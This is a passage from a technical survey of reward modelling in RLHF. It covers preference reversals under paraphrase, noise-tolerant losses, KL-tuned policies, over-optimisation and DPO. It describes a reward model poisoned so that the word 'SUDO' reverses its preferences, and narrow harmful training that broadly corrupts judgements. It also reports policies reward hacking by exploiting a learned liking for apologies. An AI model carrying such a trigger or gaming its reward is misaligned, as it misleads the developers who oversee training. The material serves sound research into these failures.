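Even without any change to the training data, a reward model may give different rewards to two versions of a response with the same meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured how often edits that preserve meaning reverse a preference that the model initially ranked correctly.

The paraphrasing test deliberately searched for rewordings that would reverse the reward model's preference. At each step, the researchers found the five tokens in each response with the greatest effect on the reward and had GPT-4o rewrite those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the preference reversed. In a second test, they added a warning to the better response, such as a statement that it might be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one. They counted a success if any of five such pairs of phrases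 reversed the preference.

| Reward model | Test data | Correct before editing | Reversed by paraphrasing | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen, 4B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen, 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
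| Beaver, 7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Beaver, 7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The last two columns are shares of the initially correct preferences. They show that an edit that reverses the preference often exists, but they don't measure how often ordinary rewording would do so. Such edits still matter for tuning, because training a policy to maximise the reward also favours wordings that score well.

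The paraphrasing results are easier to interpret than those for added phrases, because the added phrases arguably change the meaning. A person might reasonably mark down a response that ends with a statement that it is misleading. The initial accuracies also suggest that many of these preferences were already fragile. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, all three models did worse than guessing, and the few pairs they got right may have had small margins. The experiment did not count edits that turned a wrong preference into a right one.

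The researchers traced the reversals to particular internal features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier using these features recognised paraphrases of HH-RLHF responses that caused reversals 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for one using the raw activations. The feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

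Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the reversals. A learned correction to the reward restored 81.3% of the preferences that added phrases had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that paraphrasing had reversed. In the paraphrasing case, it also reversed 6.2% of the correct preferences on unedited pairs. If paraphrases that reverse preferences are rare in ordinary use, such a correction could introduce more errors than it fixes.

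Changes to the labels can also make a reward model vulnerable to particular wordings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* included a reward model that other researchers had trained on 10% poisoned data to reverse its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. Adding the word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. Without the word, the model was right on 73.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the highest accuracy of the four models tested, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

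### Narrow data with broad effects

Preference data on one subject may also change the reward model's judgements on others. Researchers had already found a similar effect in language models, called emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash reported the same effect in reward models.

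One experiment further trained two finished Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. Each model was trained for one pass on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful advice labelled as preferred. The models were then tested on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice. A different language model wrote these pairs so that the reward models could not rely on one writer's style.

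The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. After medical training it did so in 87.6% of pairs, and after financial training in 97.6%. The effect extended to areas with no obvious connection to the training data. The financially trained model preferred harmful advice about relationships 90% of the time and about home safety every time. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the medically and financially trained models preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% and 36.9% of pairs, respectively.

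The change would barely have shown up on a standard test, RewardBench 2. Overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Safety accuracy fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training, but the models still got most safety questions right. They had therefore learned to prefer plausible bad advice, not harmful content in general.

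As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. This model scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs. Its average margin in favour of sound advice fell from 37 to 3, so even harmless narrow training can greatly change the size of the margins without reversing most of them.

The geometry of the final layer explains part of this. The model computes rewards from the last-token activations, which were 27.6° apart for sound and harmful answers before the extra training. Both harmful and polite training reduced this angle to about 4°, which brought the rewards close together. Only the harmful training then tilted the activations by about another degree and reversed the order of the rewards. Most of the compression had happened after 10 of the 63 training steps, while the model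 still preferred sound advice. Puri and Prakash did not test whether the reversal could happen without compression.

The gradient formula helps explain how 1,000 pairs could have such an effect. The labels contradicted an average margin of about 36, so the model gave them almost no probability, and nearly every pair had close to the maximum weight of 1. All the labels also pushed the model in the same direction, and the new training included none of the 26 million pairs that the original Skywork models had learned from to counteract them. The experiment therefore shows how vulnerable a finished reward model is to further training, but not that 1,000 bad pairs scattered among 26 million good ones would have the same effect.

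The researchers also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, either by imitating the harmful answers or with DPO. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

| Base model and training data | Language model before training | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
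| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

One of the paper's tables gives 95.5% for the financially trained Llama reward model, but the results for the separate areas average 97.6%.

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but they tested the two kinds of model differently. A language model has no reward output, so they checked which answer it assigned a higher probability per token. That probability depends on style and familiarity as well as on any preference between the answers. DPO trains the change in a response's log-probability relative to the original model, so comparing those changes would have been closer to comparing rewards. When the models generated their own answers, the Llama model trained with DPO gave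 no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, while the models trained by imitation gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time.

Almost every configuration had only one training run, both reward models came from the same developer, and language models wrote all the pairs. The paper also does not show that a policy tuned with an altered reward model would start giving harmful advice. Developers who download a reward model or adapt one to a specialist subject should still test it far outside that subject and check its margins as well as its accuracy.

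### Losses designed for flipped labels

Instead of finding wrong labels, developers can use a loss that expects some. Suppose people's true choices favour a response with probability $p$, and some accident then reverses the recorded label with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded share is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p).$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the 80% preference for A over B would appear as 74%, and the fitted margin would fall from 1.39 to 1.05. If the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half, the majority preference in each pair stays the same. If the rate varies, as it might if annotators make more mistakes when both responses are long, some pairs can reverse.

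Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compared several corrections. Let $p$ now be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Label smoothing, known as cDPO, treats each label as partly a vote for the other response. An unbiased correction, rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Both assume one flip rate for all pairs. The researchers' own method, FA-DPO, puts the equation for $\tilde p$ directly into the likelihood and lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair:

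$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cDPO:}\quad & -(1-\varepsilon)\log p-\varepsilon\log(1-p)\\
\text{rDPO:}\quad & \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p+\varepsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
\text{FA-DPO:}\quad & -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The experiments used the DPO form of these losses, in which the language model's change in log-probability serves as the reward, but the same losses can train a separate reward model. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded choice when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

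| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

FA-DPO gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident model. With a fixed flip rate of 10%, it would have given very little weight to the harmful labels in Puri and Prakash's experiment. It would have given just as little to correct labels if the original model had been confidently wrong.

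To test the methods, Xu and colleagues altered training labels using a formula based on features such as response length, and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model ranked the test pairs correctly. ROPO is another loss designed to tolerate noise. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's responses after preference tuning to its responses before.

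| Loss | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 40% flipped | HH_Golden win rate, no added flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% | 87.0% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% | 88.4% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% | 77.3% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 98.8% | 62.0% | 70.5% |
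| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.7% |

With 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the methods that assume a uniform flip rate gain at most about 3 points over ordinary DPO, while FA-DPO gains 11. The loss in performance on clean data varies, and HH_Golden is the better dataset for measuring it because its preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. On that dataset, rDPO lowers the win rate by almost 10 points and ROPO by more than 16, although ROPO's accuracy hardly changes. FA-DPO shows no visible loss on clean data from either dataset. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

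However, the experiment suited FA-DPO. The researchers flipped every label whose score under their formula exceeded a threshold, so a model could learn the pattern of flips from the responses. FA-DPO estimates such a pattern from response length, and the competing methods do not. Real mistakes may depend on an annotator's tiredness or knowledge of the subject, which the responses do not reveal. A flip rate of 40% is also extreme compared with the 13 wrong labels that Min and colleagues' reviewers found in a random sample of 100.

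The theory behind FA-DPO does not guarantee that the method can learn the reward and the flip rates together. One theorem proves that it finds the same reward as clean data would if the flip rates are correct, and another proves that it finds the correct flip rates if the preference probabilities are correct. For a single pair, the method cannot learn both, because if 74% of the recorded labels favour one response, the true preference could be 80% with 10% of labels flipped or 74% with none flipped. Separating these explanations requires further assumptions, such as a link between labelling mistakes and response length. If longer responses also divide opinion more, the method may treat real disagreement as error and make the reward margins too large. Having several people judge some of the same pairs and rechecking a sample of labels under better conditions would give direct evidence about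 the flip rate.

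## How ambiguity and error in the reward reach the language model

The fitted rewards in the running example are 2.23 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C. Developers usually tune a language model on such rewards with a KL penalty. This optimization problem has an exact solution, so we can calculate how any ambiguity or error in the rewards changes the tuned model.

### The best policy for a given reward

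For each prompt, define the policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective of the second stage, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

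The policy $\pi$ now appears only in the last term, which is zero when $\pi=\pi_r$ and reduces the objective otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

In the running example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces each reply a third of the time, the weights are 9.33, 2.33 and 1.

| Rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
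| As fitted | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 added to each | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Doubled | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Adding $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the shift cancels. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

If the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, two rewards lead to the same tuned policy exactly when they differ by a constant for each prompt. Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the reward up to such a constant when people compare every pair and the noise level is known. In this ideal case, the comparisons determine everything about the reward that affects the tuned policy.

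An unknown noise level affects the policy. If annotators' noise is $s$ times the standard level, the fitted rewards are the true ones divided by $s$, and tuning on them with penalty $\beta$ is the same as tuning on the true rewards with penalty $\beta s$. In the earlier example of an email and a tax question, each prompt has two responses, and annotators prefer the better one 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the tuned model also gives the better response 80% of the time on both prompts. But if annotators' noise is twice as large for tax, the true margin there is 2.77, and tuning on the true rewards would produce the better explanation 94% of the time. The model therefore changes less on subjects that annotators judge less reliably, a caution that developers may well want but have not chosen.

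Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward. With four samples in the running example, this selects A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. Any other rewards in the same order would give the same figures, so the order consistency that Sun and colleagues ask for is enough here. Uses that compare scores across prompts, as in the *Poolwise* experiment, require more because they also depend on the per-prompt shift.

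### How far an error can move the policy

Suppose that, after the best choice of shift $c(x)$, the fitted reward $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response. Each weight $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is then wrong by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, apart from the shift, and so is their sum $Z$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the fitted reward, the two errors together give

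$$\big|\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, every probability is right to within a factor of 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 55.

The loss in the true objective follows from the identity above. The true reward gives $\beta\log Z$ to its own best policy and $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$ less to $\hat\pi$:

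$$\text{loss}=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to compare training methods. The divergence is an average of log-ratios, each at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ for any $\beta$. A calculation that uses the variance of the error instead of its maximum also bounds the loss by $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which is 0.02 for $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=1$.

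These bounds are reassuring because they imply that even when a weak penalty lets a small error change the policy drastically, the policy mostly swaps one response for another that is almost as good. Their weakness is that they assume the error is small for every response, including those that nobody has compared.

### Why accuracy on the training pairs is not enough

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C 33% of the time each, and a fourth reply, D, which apologises in every sentence, 1% of the time. D's true reward is −1, but the reward model has learned to score apologies highly and gives it 4. A, B and C get their true rewards. If we draw pairs of different replies from the reference policy, the reward model ranks 97% of them correctly.

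| Penalty β | KL divergence | Probability of D | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 1% | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4% | 1.55 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 12% | 2.06 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 49% | 3.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 4.56 | 99.5% | 3.99 | −0.98 |

Moderate tuning helps because it moves most of the probability to A. Further tuning moves it to D, and the true reward falls while the fitted reward keeps rising. A developer who sees only the fitted reward cannot detect this fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a response with a 2% probability under the original model has the lowest true quality and the highest fitted reward.

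The general problem is that accuracy is an average over the responses people compared, while the loss depends on the responses the tuned model produces. If $\mu$ is the distribution of compared responses and $e$ is the error in the reward after the best shift, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e^2]\le\Big(\max_y\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2].$$

For D, the ratio is 49 at $\beta=0.5$. Tuning makes this ratio large where the fitted reward is high, and overestimated rewards are more likely to be high. Shi and colleagues therefore propose judging a reward model by the squared error in its margins on pairs that the resulting policy produces. Developers can measure this error only after tuning, and only with new judgements of those pairs.

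*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an actual case of excessive apologies. The reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

### Evidence on over-optimisation

In a classic 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and tuned language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The researchers also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple rule for its effect.

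*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule. It treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in average true reward over the reference policy and $K$ the KL divergence. A standard inequality for the divergence gives $t\Delta\le K+t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which has the same square-root form as the earlier measurements.

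The data impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of $N$ Gaussian rewards is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A slightly more careful argument gives the combined bound

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, increasing the divergence above 6.4 cannot raise the bound further. For selection among $n$ samples, the usual formula for the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so this limit corresponds to about 1,600 samples. Ten times as much data would support about ten times as many samples. Nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model, so the formula for the limit is more useful for judging how the limit grows than for setting it.

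To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached when selecting among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results were similar when they replaced selection with the closed-form policy, calculated on the same sampled responses.

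The experiment clearly rules out fast growth, but it can barely separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explained 99.0% of the variation. The tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies with noiseless labels, but $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better with noisy labels. The researchers also found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would not have, and they added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The theory also does not explain why the true reward falls after its peak, which depends on the errors of actual reward models. The theory's proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average.

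Those errors can affect the true reward in several ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis of selection at the time of use in which the true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the example with D, the true reward would have kept rising if D had been as good as its score.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests more directly whether better reward models train better policies. It uses language models to judge pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes on stories, labelled the training data for smaller judges. Some of these were trained with supervised learning to give only a verdict, and others with reinforcement learning to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every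 size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 under the gold judge. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. With an untrained reasoning judge, the policy scored slightly higher at that step, at 542. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained ones.

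The gold judge gives only verdicts, so it may share blind spots with the verdict-only judges. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The evidence comparing them is therefore weaker than the evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not predict which judge would train the better policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in two-stage RLHF, in DPO and in selection among samples. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

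### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The closed-form policy is the end point of tuning, but a real model has to get there by small steps. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward for the prompt. Its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward under the policy times the typical size of $\nabla\log\pi$. If the responses that the policy produces all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero.

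*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for this reason, even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than a less accurate one. Suppose the policy produces A once in a thousand times, and otherwise produces B and C about equally often. One reward model gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.01 and 0, which ranks them correctly. Another gives them 0.5, 1 and 0, which wrongly ranks B above A. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.03 under the first model and 0.5 under the second. The second model quickly trains the policy to produce B more often than C, while the first has little effect until the policy produces A. In the long run, the first model is better because it trains the policy to produce A.

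How well a reward model works for training therefore depends on the policy being trained. The first reward model would work well for a policy that already produced A half the time. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score for all policies cannot reflect this dependence.

### Fitting the policy directly

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to derive DPO. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be

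$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is a per-prompt shift, so it cancels in the margin between two responses. Putting the margin into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

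Developers can minimise this loss on the recorded comparisons, without sampling from the policy during training.

With the 200 comparisons of the running example and $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when A is 4 times as probable as B and B is 7/3 times as probable as C. Since the probabilities sum to 1, A, B and C have probabilities of 74%, 18% and 8%, as in the two-stage method. The two methods agree here because the comparisons link all three responses and both models can represent any margins.

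### Many policies fit the same comparisons

If nobody had compared C with anything, any policy that makes A 4 times as probable as B would minimize the loss. It could give A, B and C 72%, 18% and 10%, or 8%, 2% and 90%. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as one constraint on two unknown probabilities, which leaves a line of optimal solutions. A disconnected comparison graph causes the same ambiguity in the reward, but here it is in the policy.

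A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, so most of them, like C, never appear in the data. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, point out that one such response is enough to make the best fit non-unique. Many policies then minimise the loss, but only one of them is the policy that the two-stage objective would select under the true reward.

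In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study the more typical case in which each pair has one label, no response appears in two pairs, and the policy can set every probability freely. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every losing response goes to zero and every winning response keeps some probability, however small. Almost all of the probability can therefore go to texts outside the training data. Raising $\beta$ changes how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimise the loss.

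Training can shift probability from the preferred response to responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple policy that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose the preferred response is "I am sorry for the delay" and the rejected one is "I am late for the delay". "Sorry" is the only word in the preferred response that is missing from the rejected one, so training shifts probability from the preferred response towards "sorry sorry sorry sorry sorry sorry". Real language models take context into account, but a milder version of the effect occurs in them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the preferred and rejected responses can both become less likely while responses outside the data become more likely.

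A separate reward model does not remove the ambiguity, because the comparisons constrain C's reward no more than they constrain its probability. The reward model does give C a finite score, based on its resemblance to other texts, and the second stage applies the KL penalty to the responses that the policy produces. By contrast, DPO calculates its loss only on the recorded pairs.

Hong and colleagues add comparisons to the loss by treating responses to other prompts as extra losers, since a soup recipe is almost certainly a worse answer to the professor than either recorded reply. After ordinary DPO, the policy's implied rewards for these mismatched responses were not much lower than those for the recorded losers, although they should have been. Their method consistently scored better than DPO on public benchmarks. In theory it has a unique solution, but only when it compares the winner with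 every possible text. In practice, mismatched responses are easy to reject, so they provide little information about bad replies that are fluent and relevant.

### When each method does better

Even with unlimited data, the two methods can give different results if one of the networks is too limited. Shi and colleagues compare the policies by the true objective, which includes the KL penalty.

| | Policy network can represent the ideal policy | Policy network cannot |
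|---|---|---|
| Reward network can represent the true reward | Both methods reach the ideal policy | Two-stage method at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward network cannot | DPO at least as good, sometimes better | Equal if both networks can express the same margins; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy network is limited, the two-stage method still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead selects the policy whose implied margins best fit the comparisons. When only the reward network is limited, the first stage loses information that DPO keeps.

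Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. It can beat both methods when the two networks have the same limitations, because the fit then concentrates on the responses the policy produces. It does not close the gap when only the policy network is limited.

Shi and colleagues find that the separate reward model has an advantage when data is limited, even if both networks are adequate and equally large. In their example, the policy writes two tokens, and only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. The reward model scores the finished text and can learn the weights of those few features directly. The policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so its probabilities must also reflect the quality of the possible continuations, which can depend on all $d$ features.

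With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=4{,}096$, the reward model's bound falls to 1 at on the order of 80 comparisons, and DPO's at about 4,000. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, however, so beyond roughly 200,000 comparisons the two bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. A slower way to fit the reward, which searches for the best set of $k$ features, has an error of order $k\log d/n$ and keeps its advantage over DPO as $n$ grows.

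The experiments used a language model with 774 million parameters and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by DPO, especially with little data. When both networks were limited, the two-stage method and DPO did not perform equally, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model.

The methods also differ in the data they require. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) recount a theorem that DPO needs comparisons covering the responses of every policy it might choose, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs them to cover the best policy's responses. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's ability to try responses outside the dataset. That ability helps only if the reward model scores those responses correctly, and D's reward model did not.

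### Choosing under the worst reward consistent with the data

When several rewards fit the comparisons equally well, most methods in effect pick one and optimise it as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose worst result over all these rewards is least bad. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards consistent with the data and $\ell(r,\pi)$ is how far $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for $r$, they solve

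$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ell(r,\pi).$$

This expression measures how serious the ambiguity is. It is zero for a per-prompt shift, which does not affect the best policy. If it is too large, the developers need more data, because no other policy has a better guarantee.

Fisch and colleagues use a different criterion, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

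The second term is needed because the best policy would otherwise depend on which reward the developers set to zero. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, nobody has compared C, and C's reward is known only to lie between 2 below and 4 above B's. Without the second term, if B's reward is set to zero, the worst case is that C has a low reward, and the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives C 3% of the time. If C's reward is set to zero instead, the worst case is that A and B have low rewards, and the policy gives C 92% of the time. Subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels the constant that this choice adds to every reward, so both conventions lead to the same policy.

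The table compares four choices in this example. The last two columns show the worst result as C's reward varies over its range.

| Choice | A | B | C | Change from reference | Shortfall from best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 1.19 |
| Trust a fit that scores C 4 above B | 6.7% | 1.7% | 91.6% | −2.30 | 3.05 |
| Maximise the guaranteed improvement | 53.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | +0.15 | 1.04 |
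| Minimise the largest shortfall | 47.3% | 11.8% | 40.9% | −0.08 | 0.83 |

Maximising the guaranteed improvement leaves C's probability unchanged and relies only on what the data show, that A is better than B. If C is excellent, this policy misses a large improvement. Minimising the largest shortfall gives C a little more probability, so the resulting policy could be slightly worse than the reference policy.

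The first of these policies is also the best policy for the reward that puts C 0.92 above B. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is always the best policy for some reward in the set, namely the one whose best policy is closest to the reference. This holds only if the set includes averages of its members. If C's reward could only be −2 or 4, the policy in the table would still have the largest guaranteed improvement, but it would not be the best policy for either reward.

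The set of rewards largely determines the result. If the set is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward, and if it is too large, the policy can hardly change from the reference policy. In the example, if the data were also consistent with B being better than A, the guaranteed improvement would be zero and the developers would have to keep the reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues tested their approach on summaries, with training data in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. In one version, the set consisted of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. Their methods did about as well as DPO when the data had no length bias and significantly better when it did, as judged by the model that had supplied the labels. They knew which bias to vary, but developers who don't know which bias affects their data may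 build a set that omits the true reward.

Too much caution can also make results worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard worst-case method reached a lower peak gold reward than PPO with no protection. The paper instead proposes minimising the largest shortfall over rewards within a chosen distance of the fitted one. Someone still has to choose that distance, and the comparisons cannot show how wrong the reward model is about responses nobody has compared.

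## The two stages as a bilevel estimation problem

In a bilevel problem, a leader chooses first and a follower responds with whatever is best for its own objective. The leader's objective depends on that response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Several recent papers describe preference tuning in these terms, but they differ on whether the policy or the reward model is the leader.

The policy has parameters $\theta$ and the reward model has parameters $\omega$. As before, the tuning objective $J(\theta,\omega)$ is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. The average Bradley-Terry loss is $L(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb{E}[\ell_\omega(x,y,y')]$, where $\ell_\omega$ is the loss on one comparison. $L$ can depend on $\theta$ because the policy may generate the responses that people compare.

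### Fixed data

In ordinary two-stage training, developers collect the comparisons once. If $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the loss on that dataset, they solve

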